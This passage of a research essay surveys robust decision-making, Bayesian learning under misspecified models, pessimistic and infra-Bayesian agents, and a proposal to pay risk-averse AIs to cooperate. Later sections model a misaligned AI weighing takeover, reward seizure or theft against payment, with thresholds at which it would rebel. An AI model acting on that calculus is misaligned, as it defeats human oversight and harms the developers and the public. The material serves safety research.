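where $E[W]$ is expected utility, $E[W_{0.01}]$ is the average utility in the worst 1% of futures (about 27 of them), and $\beta$ is the planner's confidence in the probabilities. Under the second, the planner maximises expected utility but keeps the average of the worst 1% above a floor.

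They rejected plain maximin partly because the worst future depends on how many futures the analyst runs. A larger sample contains more extreme futures, so the recommended policy could change simply because the analyst ran more of them.

A planner who maximised expected utility would cut emissions by about 15% in 2015 and 40% in 2100. One who considered only the worst 1% of cases would cut them by just over 20% in 2015 and about 80% in 2100. The difference is large in 2100 but small in 2015, when the planner has to act.

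The researchers put the results on a scale where 0 is the worst outcome of doing nothing and 100 is the best. All the strategies between the two extreme strategies have an expected utility between 86 and 89, but their average utility in the worst 1% of futures ranges from 45 to 65. A planner can therefore avoid much of the damage in the worst futures with little loss of expected utility. Beyond a certain point, though, further small improvements in the worst cases reduce expected utility sharply.

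The two cautious rules produced almost identical strategies, so a strategist can use the rule whose input she finds easier to judge, either her confidence in the probabilities or the lowest average she would tolerate in the worst futures.

With $\beta$ at 0.8, the average of the worst 1% is already about 62. This setting is more cautious than it may look, because the formula gives the worst 1% of futures a total weight of $0.8\times1\%+20\%$, or about 21%. A Bayesian would choose the same strategy if she thought its worst outcomes were about 21 times as likely as the model implies. Whether that is reasonable depends on how far she trusts the model's estimates of extreme warming, which causes most of the worst outcomes.

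McInerney and colleagues also supposed that scientists would discover in 2075 whether warming can stop the Atlantic circulation. The discovery would hardly affect a planner who maximised expected utility, because the threshold had little influence on her policy, or one who considered only the worst 1% of cases, because she would cut emissions deeply anyway to guard against extreme warming. A planner whose decision rule fell between these two would cut more or less depending on what scientists found. The discovery would be worth about 20% of 2005 world output to her, or roughly \$12 trillion. The value of research can therefore depend heavily on the decision rule, even when everyone uses the same probabilities.

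### A hundred models instead of one

All these results come from one model. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), Rennels, Errickson and colleagues built 100 models by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, five estimates of the damage from warming, and different assumptions about removing CO2 from the air. They found the policy that maximised expected welfare in each model, then tested each policy in all 100 models.

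| Rule | When emissions reach zero |
|---|---|
| Smallest largest regret | 2050 |
| Smallest average regret | 2050 |
| Highest expected welfare, with all models equally likely | Nearly 30 years later |

Under the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, peak warming averages 2.2 °C and does not exceed 2.6 °C in any model, after averaging over each model's uncertain parameters. Across all policies and models, peak warming averages 2.6 °C and reaches 5 °C.

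The cautious policy cuts emissions quickly because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little. The largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The highest regrets come mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the losses build up over time.

Rennels and colleagues take the similar results for largest and average regret as a sign that their finding does not depend much on the form of regret. But there is a puzzle here. Averaged over $N$ equally weighted models, the regret of policy $a$ is

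$$\frac1N\sum_s R(a,s)=\frac1N\sum_s \max_b u(b,s)-\frac1N\sum_s u(a,s)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so the policy with the smallest average regret should also have the highest average welfare. Yet the two policies in the table reach zero emissions nearly thirty years apart. This may be because the researchers chose the regret-minimising policy from their 100 candidates, while the expected-welfare policy was an additional one. The units may also differ, for example if the researchers converted losses into money separately in each model. Neither explanation involves aversion to regret. Only the rule based on the largest regret clearly departs from expected value.

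The result also depends on which models the researchers could include. They had five estimates of climate damage but, as they acknowledge, few alternatives for the cost of cutting emissions. If some models had made fast cuts much more expensive, cutting too fast would have caused more regret, and the cautious policy might have cut emissions more slowly. Their policies also follow a fixed path, so they can't start slowly and speed up if the damage turns out to be severe.

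### Robustness measures can disagree with one another

Researchers often test these methods on a simpler problem, in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a shallow lake. Polluting benefits the town, but beyond an unknown threshold the lake changes abruptly and may never recover. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) used this problem to compare expected utility, the precautionary principle and robust rules. According to McInerney and colleagues' summary, robust strategies were preferable when there was deep uncertainty about a possible catastrophe and the decision-makers had enough options to find a robust one. The second condition matters because changing the rule does not help much if every available policy is fragile.

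"Robust" can also mean several things. Suppose the town has three possible pollution limits and considers five futures, with these invented scores:

| Limit | Very fragile lake | Fragile | Medium | Resilient | Very resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Moderate | 5 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Loose | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each limit comes first on at least one measure (best results in bold):

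| Measure | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score | **50** | 5 | 0 |
| Average score minus its standard deviation | **50** | 33 | 11 |
| Average score | 50 | **61** | 60 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 50 | **45** | 75 |
| Median score | 50 | 75 | **100** |
| Share of futures with a score of at least 90 | 0% | 0% | **60%** |

*On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) draws on a 2018 comparison by McPhail and colleagues to explain how robustness measures differ. Some use a policy's own scores, while others, such as regret, compare the policy with the alternatives. The measures also differ in how many extreme futures they include and how they combine the results into one number, such as an average or a measure of spread.

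In the lake example, the choice of futures matters as much as the formula. If the town excludes a very fragile lake as too unlikely, the moderate limit scores 75 in every remaining future and has both the highest worst-case score and the smallest maximum regret. An analyst who calls a policy the most robust should therefore say which measure she used and which futures she left out.

Bartholomew and Kwakkel used the lake to compare three ways of finding candidate policies for RDM. In the first, the analyst searches for policies that do well in one reference future, then tests them in many others. In the second, she repeats the search in several futures in which the first policies did badly. In the third, she searches directly for policies that are robust across a set of futures. The more she considered robustness during the search, the more robust the policies were, but the worse they did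 in individual reference futures, a loss engineers call the "price of robustness".

Policies that adapted to new observations were more robust, but they gave up no less performance to achieve this. The second way of searching gave a reasonable compromise and needed only moderate computing power. These results suggest that analysts should consider robustness when they design options as well as when they choose between them, since testing only compares policies that are already on the list.

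### What carries over to AI policy

These studies score strategies with the same models, or sets of models, used to choose them, so they can show whether two methods agree but not which would do better in reality. They also leave out the people who would use the results. Lempert's case against relying on predictions is partly a claim about how people behave when they receive a forecast, and studies with simulated planners cannot test that claim.

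Changing the model can matter more than changing the decision rule. In an older version of DICE, the same threshold in the Atlantic circulation led a planner who maximised expected utility to cut emissions more. In the version that McInerney and colleagues used, it made almost no difference because baseline CO2 levels were lower. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reports that adding five tipping points that can trigger one another raised a model's initial estimate of the harm from an extra tonne of carbon nearly eightfold. That model uses a single set of probabilities and a risk-averse planner, so a strategist can reach very cautious conclusions without adopting a robustness method.

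The decision rule can matter even when the evidence stays the same. *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (Drouet et al., 2015) uses evidence from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to rank limits on total CO2 emissions for 2010–2100 under several decision criteria. It concludes that attitudes to uncertainty matter as much as the discount rate, which economists have argued about for much longer.

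Climate planners also know from experience that models can share an error. Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues (2012), in *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, point out that all the analyses behind the IPCC's 2007 estimates of sea-level rise misrepresented the movement of ice. The range of estimates therefore understated the uncertainty, and no rule for choosing among those models could have corrected the shared error.

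They also warn against averaging forecasts. For Ghana, one climate model predicted 20% more rain by the end of the century and another predicted 30% less. An engineer who designed a dam for the average, a fall of 5%, might build one that suited neither future. This is a good objection to planning for an average forecast but not to expected value, because a Bayesian would average each dam's performance across the two futures, not the forecasts themselves.

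AI policy resembles these problems in two important ways. There may be a threshold, such as the point at which people can no longer switch a system off, and crossing it may be irreversible. It therefore seems worth looking for options in AI policy too that protect against the worst cases while making the average outcome only slightly worse, though such options may not exist.

But a strategist has nothing like the physics and temperature records behind a climate model. Cai reports that researchers found the climate part of the 2016 version of DICE to be miscalibrated, even though it could draw on both. Jones's models of AI risk resemble the economic part of DICE, with an assumed probability of extinction in place of the climate model. A strategist could run such a model through thousands of futures, but those futures would mostly reflect the model's assumptions.

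She also has less time. Hallegatte and colleagues study dams and ports that last 30 to 200 years, and McInerney and colleagues let their planners wait until 2075 for new information about the ocean. If Christiano is right that a takeover is a serious risk within three years, she may not have time to build and check a comparable model.

Robustness does not always favour caution. Giving more weight to bad outcomes led to faster emission cuts because, in these models, emitting too much was far more harmful than cutting too much. With AI, delay could also be very harmful, which is why the long pause came last under minimax regret in the three-policy example.

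## What an AI agent should do when its model of the world is wrong

Unlike a climate planner, an AI agent gets frequent feedback on its choices, but it still can't count on learning to correct a bad model. In Bayesian theory, the agent's predictions about the course of action it is following will eventually match what happens if it gives the true environment any probability above zero. This condition is called realizability, and an agent in the real world can't expect to meet it.

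### Why the truth is missing from the agent's list

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives two main reasons why an agent's model of the world can be wrong. First, the world is too complex, and an agent cannot hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than it can perform. Second, the agent is part of the world, so a complete model of the world would have to contain a complete model of the agent. Other agents add to the difficulty. Two rival trading programs cannot both have perfect models of each other, because each would then contain a perfect model of itself.

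One reader of Gelb's essay replied that an agent can sometimes identify the right hypothesis without being able to compute it. Suppose a hidden rule labels every network with either the size of its largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of its largest group in which no two points are connected. Both numbers are very hard to compute for large networks. But the agent can submit a network of 50 points, all connected to each other, and the label will be 50 under the first rule and 1 under the second. Another commenter answered that such cases are contrived, and that no class of hypotheses broad enough to include an exact description of the universe would be practical to learn. That seems right, so the important question is how much harm results when the agent's hypotheses don't include the true one.

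A wrong model sometimes does little harm. Gelb imagines an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed, unknown bias and predicts each flip from the share of heads so far. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the prediction settles at 50%, which misses the pattern but gets the average right. If the coin instead gives 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, the prediction never settles. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, but the next run is twice as long and contains only the other side.

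### How evidence can strengthen a false belief

An agent whose hypotheses are all false may still become certain of one of them, like the Bayesian in Lanzani's coin example. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that, when independent observations come from one fixed source, a Bayesian's beliefs converge on whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth. Distance here is the relative entropy of the true distribution with respect to the one the hypothesis predicts. Hansen and Sargent's rule also uses relative entropy.

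The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give an example that can be restated with a coin. The coin lands heads two thirds of the time, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, 80% heads and 50% heads. Their distances from the truth are 0.049 and 0.057, respectively. This small difference accumulates with every flip. After 900 flips with 600 heads, an agent that first considered both equally likely gives odds of about 1,230 to 1 in favour of 80%. It would then pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 on heads and is really worth 67 cents.

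The data should have made the agent suspicious of both hypotheses. With an 80% chance of heads, 900 flips should give about 720 heads, and 600 is ten standard deviations below that. But Bayes's rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so a terrible fit does not lower the agent's confidence in one if the alternative fits even worse. In a more extreme case from the same notes, an agent is sure that heads come up either 70% or 30% of the time, and then sees nothing but heads. With each flip it becomes more confident that the rate is 70%, and therefore that three in ten future flips will be tails.

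When two hypotheses are equally wrong, chance can make one look far more likely than the other. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives the example of a fair coin and two hypotheses, that it lands heads 20% or 80% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and each tail divides them by four. If the odds start even, 55 heads and 45 tails bring them to about a million to one, although more than a third of runs of 100 fair flips are at least that uneven.

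The paper's remedy is to learn more slowly, by raising the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power below 1. With a power of one quarter, evidence that favors one hypothesis over another by a million to one counts as only about 32 to one. In experiments with a wrong regression model, this method predicted well from small samples on which ordinary Bayesian inference did very badly. But it does not supply the missing hypothesis, so in the example with two thirds heads, the agent would still become certain of 80% heads, only later.

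An agent's own behaviour also affects which false hypothesis it comes to believe. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners whose actions shape the data they see. Their beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses that fit best given how often they have taken each action so far. A self-driving car that has only driven on dry roads could settle on a model that describes dry roads well, and still trust that model when it first meets ice. Lanzani's rule, under which an agent becomes more cautious as its models fit worse, would not help, because the car's past data would show no sign of a poor fit.

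### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. In a robust Markov decision process, a set of possible distributions replaces each single distribution. The agent then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the best expected total reward $G$ under the least favourable model $M$ in the set $\mathcal{M}$:

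$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\ \mathbb{E}^{M}_{\pi}[G]$$

This is maxmin expected utility applied to a sequence of choices. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to a desired state with a probability between 50% and 80%, and to the only other possible state with a probability between 20% and 40%. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so the desired state's probability is 60% in the worst case, and the agent plans as if it were 60%.

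Computers can solve such problems efficiently if the sets are convex and the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently. But the independence assumption can make the agent too cautious. A car of uncertain mass has the same mass throughout a journey, yet under this assumption the worst case can be a car that is heavy whenever it needs to accelerate and light whenever a gust of wind hits it.

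The designers also need a way to construct the sets. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that earlier robust methods assume approximate knowledge of every transition, including those around the states the agent is supposed to avoid. Somebody would have to visit the dangerous states to gain that knowledge.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

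Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule but chooses policies by their worst case. It starts with a prior over many models of the world. Before each choice, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold $\beta$. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models. If four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3% and $\beta$ is 95%, the agent considers only the first three, which total 97%.

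Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

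The main theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, provided the agent's models are complex enough to detect it. The designers need not know how to define the event. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true world. The proof imagines a twin of the true world that is identical until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero forever. The constant $c_E$ is the twin's prior probability divided by $w$. As long as $E$ has not happened, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true world, so learning never reduces the twin's probability relative to the truth. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin is always among the models that the agent considers, and causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or calls the mentor.

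In the long run, the agent also gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of one half, and the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

However, the guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Suppose the true world has a prior probability of 1% and its twin is a thousandth as likely. To keep the chance of causing $E$ below 1%, $1-\beta$ must be below one in ten million, so the agent has to take seriously models that it considers almost certainly false. A long period of watching the mentor would relax this requirement. If it raised the probability of the true world to 50%, $1-\beta$ could be as high as five in a million. The theorem also covers good events,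 so an agent this pessimistic would probably leave any unprecedented discovery to its mentor.

Cohen and Hutter suggest, more informally, that pessimism could stop an agent from seizing control of its own reward. An agent may be unable to tell whether its reward is the number an operator types or the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent would not, because it would evaluate the takeover using the model in which reward is the operator's satisfaction, and the takeover would displease the operator.

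All these proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless if the models include every computable world, but no real computer could run such an agent, and Gelb's argument applies to any agent that a real computer could run. Their design therefore solves the problem for an agent that gives the right hypothesis too little weight, but it may not help an agent that lacks that hypothesis.

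### Infra-Bayesianism: hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to avoid assuming realizability (AXRP interview with Kosoy, 2021). Its hypotheses may describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis can state that every second digit of a sequence is zero, even if the other digits are too complex for the agent to model. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* compares this to learning that a hot stove burns, which people manage without modeling the rest of the world. The agent assumes the worst about whatever its hypothesis leaves open.

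Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind for simple repeated choices. Its beliefs consist of affine measures. Each has an ordinary probability distribution $\mu$ over complete histories, a weight $\lambda$ and a fixed amount $b$, and it values a reward function $f$ at

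$$a(f)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$$

The agent holds a set $\Psi$ of these measures. It judges each policy by its lower expectation, which is the lowest value that any measure in the set gives it, and chooses the policy for which this is highest:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f]=\inf_{a\in\Psi}a(f)$$

The agent can combine hypotheses in a classical or a Knightian mixture. Suppose an action gains 10 in a safe world and loses 20 in a risky one, while doing nothing is worth 2 in both. In a classical mixture, the agent weights the worlds, say 90% safe and 10% risky, and averages. The action is then worth 7, so the agent takes it. In a Knightian mixture, the agent keeps both worlds in its set of hypotheses without weights and judges each option by its worst case. The action is then worth −20, so the agent does nothing. The agent can also nest the two mixtures, averaging over quantities for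 which it has statistics and taking the worst case over the rest.

If every $\lambda$ is 1 and every $b$ is zero, this is again maxmin expected utility. The weights and fixed amounts matter when the agent learns something. After an observation $L$, each measure changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \to\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

Here $\mu L$ keeps only the histories that fit the observation. The term added to $b$ is the reward, under the reward function $g$, that the agent expected from the histories it has just ruled out. A final rescaling does not change how policies are ranked.

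The update prevents the reversal in the example with Ellsberg's urn, where the buyer of the flexible ticket planned to bet on black but switched to red when she heard that the ball was not yellow. Suppose the urn holds $n$ black balls and $60-n$ yellow ones. An infra-Bayesian in her place would carry forward the value of the \$100 prize on yellow, $100(60-n)/90$ dollars, and add it to the value of each bet:

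$$\text{black: }\frac{100n}{90}+\frac{100(60-n)}{90}=66.67,\qquad \text{red: }\frac{100\times30}{90}+\frac{100(60-n)}{90}\ \ge\ 33.33$$

A bet on black is worth \$66.67 whatever $n$ is, while a bet on red is worth only \$33.33 in the worst case, so the agent keeps to the plan. But its choice, like that of Hanany and Klibanoff's decider, depends on the prize on yellow, which it can no longer win. Without that prize, the same news would lead the agent to bet on red.

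### Opponents who predict the agent

Gelb argues that worst-case beliefs protect an agent from opponents who can predict it. In the example, a predictor called Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A correct answer wins \$1.10, a wrong one loses \$1, and the player may refuse to bet. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes his answer is independent of the correct one, so he expects to gain 5 cents and plays. But Omega predicts his answers to both questions and asks one he will get wrong if it can. It can do so three times out of four, so Bob loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An infra-Bayesian player considers every way Omega might choose the question, sees that she would lose money on average in the worst case, and refuses to bet.

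A Bayesian can also refuse, if he thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that an Omega is predicting him. Gelb argues that he must then accept an odd causal structure, in which his answer is linked to whether it is correct. But the infra-Bayesian would refuse even if an honest host picked the questions at random, and so would give up 5 cents a round.

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, another prediction puzzle. An open box holds \$1, and a closed box holds \$10 only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the dollar behind. Leaving the dollar pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. However, they had given the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

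It is less clear how well infra-Bayesian agents do in general. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the guarantees proved so far "pretty weak", though better than those for ordinary learners. Oddly, an agent that expects the worst may act badly when things go better than any of its hypotheses can explain. For example, if the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, the guarantee no longer rules out touching the hot stove. Hypotheses detailed enough to explain most good events would solve this, but nobody has shown how detailed they need to be.

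Neither theory deals well with traps, meaning actions with irreversible consequences. Suppose one of two moves leads to permanent bliss and the other to permanent misery, and the agent does not know which is which. No policy does well in both possible worlds, and the agent cannot experiment first.

### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues compared their infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine. In one test, the first arm paid out with a probability between 30% and 70% and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%, and these probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed at least a 40% chance of a payout. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, so some chose the first arm. Aryal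 and colleagues concede that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, because its average chance of a payout under that prior is 60%, compared with 50% for the first.

In the harder test, one arm paid 1 with a probability of 70% and the other with a probability of 30%, and the agents did not know which was which. Risky worlds also had a trap, a small chance of losing 1,000 on the better-paying arm, while safe worlds did not. The infra-Bayesian agent averaged over which arm paid more, but took the worst case over whether the world was safe. Some of the Bayesian agents were "greedy", always choosing the arm with the highest expected value. Others used Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true.

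| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior on risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
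| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct odds, and far better than one that assigned risk a very low probability. But it lost 39.6 through caution when nearly all worlds were safe, while the greedy Bayesian agent lost 0.4.

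The regrets also show how much was at stake on each pull. In a safe world, an agent that chooses the worse arm gives up $0.7-0.3=0.4$ per pull, so a regret of 40 means 100 pulls. In a risky world, the regrets are consistent with a loss of 9.6 for each pull of the trapped arm. That is what a 1% chance of losing 1,000 costs, less the 0.4 by which the arm otherwise pays more. An agent that knows which arm pays more and gives risk a probability $r$ should therefore avoid that arm if

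$$9.6\,r>0.4\,(1-r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad r>4\%$$

Once it knew which arm gave the higher reward, a Bayesian with a prior of 5% or 50% would have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The Bayesian that failed had a prior of 1% when the truth was 99%. The experiment therefore shows the harm of a badly overconfident prior and is not evidence against averaging itself.

The infra-Bayesian agent does have the advantage that nobody has to choose its prior on risk. But its caution doesn't depend on how likely a risky world is, or on how much worse that world is. Suppose the chance of losing 1,000 in a risky world were 0.05% instead of 1%. Pulling the trapped arm there would then be only 0.1 worse on average than avoiding it, and a Bayesian would avoid it only if the probability of a risky world exceeded 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent would still avoid it, and would give up 0.4 per pull in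 a safe world.

Every agent's hypotheses also included the true world, since both kinds of agent considered safe and risky worlds with the right payoffs. The overconfident Bayesian had a bad prior over a correct set of hypotheses, which is a milder problem than the one infra-Bayesianism is meant to solve. Testing the harder problem would require a danger that no agent had included in its hypotheses.

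The agent also handles only a small set of hypotheses, a finite number of outcomes, and choices that do not change the situation it will face next. Aryal and colleagues say that continuous environments, large sets of hypotheses and modern neural networks remain open problems.

### How language models respond to unknown odds

Agents built on language models do not normally have an explicit prior or a set of affine measures, so researchers have to infer their attitude to ambiguity from their choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave several models a version of Ellsberg's choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unknown mixture. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, a far stronger preference than people usually show. By contrast, the agents that Grau-Moya and colleagues describe become indifferent to ambiguity when they learn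 purely from reward. Language models learn first from human writing, which includes many discussions of Ellsberg's urn, so they may partly be repeating an answer they learned there.

The preference was not stable either. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a version of Olmo3-7B, became more willing to choose the unknown urn when the researchers steered them towards sadness. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) also reports unstable decisions when the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Developers should not rely on such an unstable preference to keep an agent safe.

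The urn question also states that the odds are unknown, whereas in practice an agent has to notice this for itself. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents to do so with an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions tend to differ in unfamiliar situations. The agent sees these differences and learns from experience how to respond, for example by preferring the option whose payoffs it knows. In simple decision tasks, agents trained this way did become sensitive to ambiguity.

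The method depends on the models disagreeing when they are wrong, and they may not. Suppose several Bayesian learners considered only two possibilities for the coin that lands heads two thirds of the time: an 80% chance of heads and a 50% chance. After enough flips, they would all settle on 80%, and the agent would have no warning that they were wrong.

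## Making an AI agent cautious through its utility function

Worst-case rules make an agent cautious by changing how it decides. A designer can instead have the agent maximize expected utility but change its utility function so that each extra dollar is worth less than the last. Such an agent turns down gambles that offer a small chance of an enormous gain. Similarly, a ceiling on utility lowered the risk worth taking for wealth in Jones's calculations.

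Suppose an agent can take \$40 or toss a fair coin and win \$100 if it lands heads. A sufficiently risk-averse agent takes the \$40. An agent that is averse only to ambiguity tosses the coin, because it knows the odds and the toss is worth \$50 on average. Now suppose the coin is bent, and the chance of winning could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If the risk-averse agent's best estimate is still 50%, it values the toss as before and still takes the \$40. The ambiguity-averse agent now takes the \$40 too, because it assumes the chance of winning is only 30% and so values the toss at \$30.

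### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, a June 2026 paper from the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about their own money, computing power and other resources. They imagine an AI that ends up wanting only to make paperclips. If it says so, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by attempting a takeover. Developers could give it something to lose by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money as it likes, within limits.

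Paying a risk-neutral AI would be absurdly expensive. If it thought a takeover had a 50% chance of success, it would want more than half the universe. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend aiming for the utility function

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and $\alpha$ sets how risk-averse it is. Utility is 0 at zero wealth and can never exceed 1, however much the AI owns.

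Their main example uses $\alpha=0.01$. A takeover has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. If it succeeds, the AI's utility is almost exactly 1, so the attempt has an expected utility of 0.5. The developers offer a payment of $x$ dollars for cooperating, but the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x})>0.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x>100\ln\frac{0.51}{0.01}\approx 393.2$$

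An offer of \$394 is therefore enough. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day.

More generally, if the AI gives payment a probability $q$ and a successful takeover a probability $p$, the offer must exceed

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{q}{q-p}$$

The table gives the smallest sufficient offer at $\alpha=0.01$, in whole dollars.

| AI's trust that it will be paid | 10% chance of takeover | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
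|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | \$22 | \$394 | None | None |
| 95% | \$12 | \$75 | \$295 | None |
| 99.5% | \$11 | \$70 | \$235 | \$530 |

Whether the AI trusts its developers to pay matters much more than how much they offer. A few hundred dollars is usually enough if the AI thinks its developers are more likely to pay than a takeover is to succeed, but no amount is enough if it thinks the reverse. Thornley and MacAskill argue that small sums are also easier to promise credibly, because developers can build up a long record of paying them.

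### Why this utility function

Economists call this form constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's choices between gambles do not depend on how rich it is. An AI that became bolder as it grew richer would be more likely to rebel after earning wages for years. Trainers can also tell which choice to reward without knowing how much the AI owns or expects to earn.

Thornley and MacAskill considered rank-dependent rules such as Buchak's, which give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify. These rules break the independence axiom, so an opponent could exploit the agent with a money pump, and a clever agent might notice this and abandon the rule. An agent with an exponential utility function avoids this problem because it maximises expected utility in the ordinary way.

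Reweighting probabilities also does not make the AI cheap to pay. Suppose the AI uses the weighting from Pettigrew's extinction argument, $R(x)=x^{1.5}$, and its utility is proportional to its wealth. It would then value a 50% chance of the universe as much as about 35% of the universe for certain, which is still more than anyone could pay. The ceiling on utility brings the price down to \$394, and a rank-dependent rule would need a ceiling too.

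An agent with exponential utility also stays cautious when the gamble is repeated. Suppose it can choose between \$40 and the coin toss a hundred times. The tosses would bring in more than \$4,000 about 97% of the time, so many risk-averse agents that would refuse a single toss would accept all hundred. With $\alpha=0.01$, one toss is worth about \$38 to the agent and a hundred independent tosses are worth about \$3,800, so it still takes the guaranteed \$4,000. This matters for an AI that runs as thousands of copies, which might otherwise all agree to gamble.

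### Too powerful or too timid

The scheme fails for an AI that is nearly certain of winning. Even if the AI were sure of receiving \$800, it would rebel once it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%. It could also collect wages for years and rebel when its chances were that high. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payment will not stop extremely powerful systems from rebelling. They hope that developers can first pay weaker ones to reveal their real goals and help with safety research. That seems reasonable, but it means the method mainly delays the problem, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime.

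Too much risk aversion causes a different failure. Suppose the AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of \$394 or steal \$10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. At $\alpha=0.01$, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. At $\alpha=0.1$, the values are 0.51 and 0.63. The AI prefers to steal when $\alpha$ is above about 0.07, and a larger payment would not help because \$394 already gives it almost as much utility as the whole universe would.

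Even the AI in the main example would steal anything over about \$70 at those odds. Developers would have to make payment more certain or successful theft less certain.

There is more room for error in the other direction. With $\alpha$ at 0.000001, the necessary offer is about \$3.9 million, or roughly \$1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for superintelligent labour. Training therefore does not have to produce an exact value of $\alpha$.

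### Does caution carry over to enormous stakes?

Today's models are much less cautious than the proposal requires. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, 2026) offered six models a choice between a sure sum and an even chance of \$5 million or \$15 million. Claude Sonnet 5, the most cautious of the six, valued the gamble at about \$7.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at about \$9.2 million, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at close to the average of \$10 million. An agent with $\alpha=0.01$ would accept a sure \$5,000,070 instead of the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues also found that newer models tend to be closer to risk-neutral, probably because they more often calculate the expected value and choose by it.

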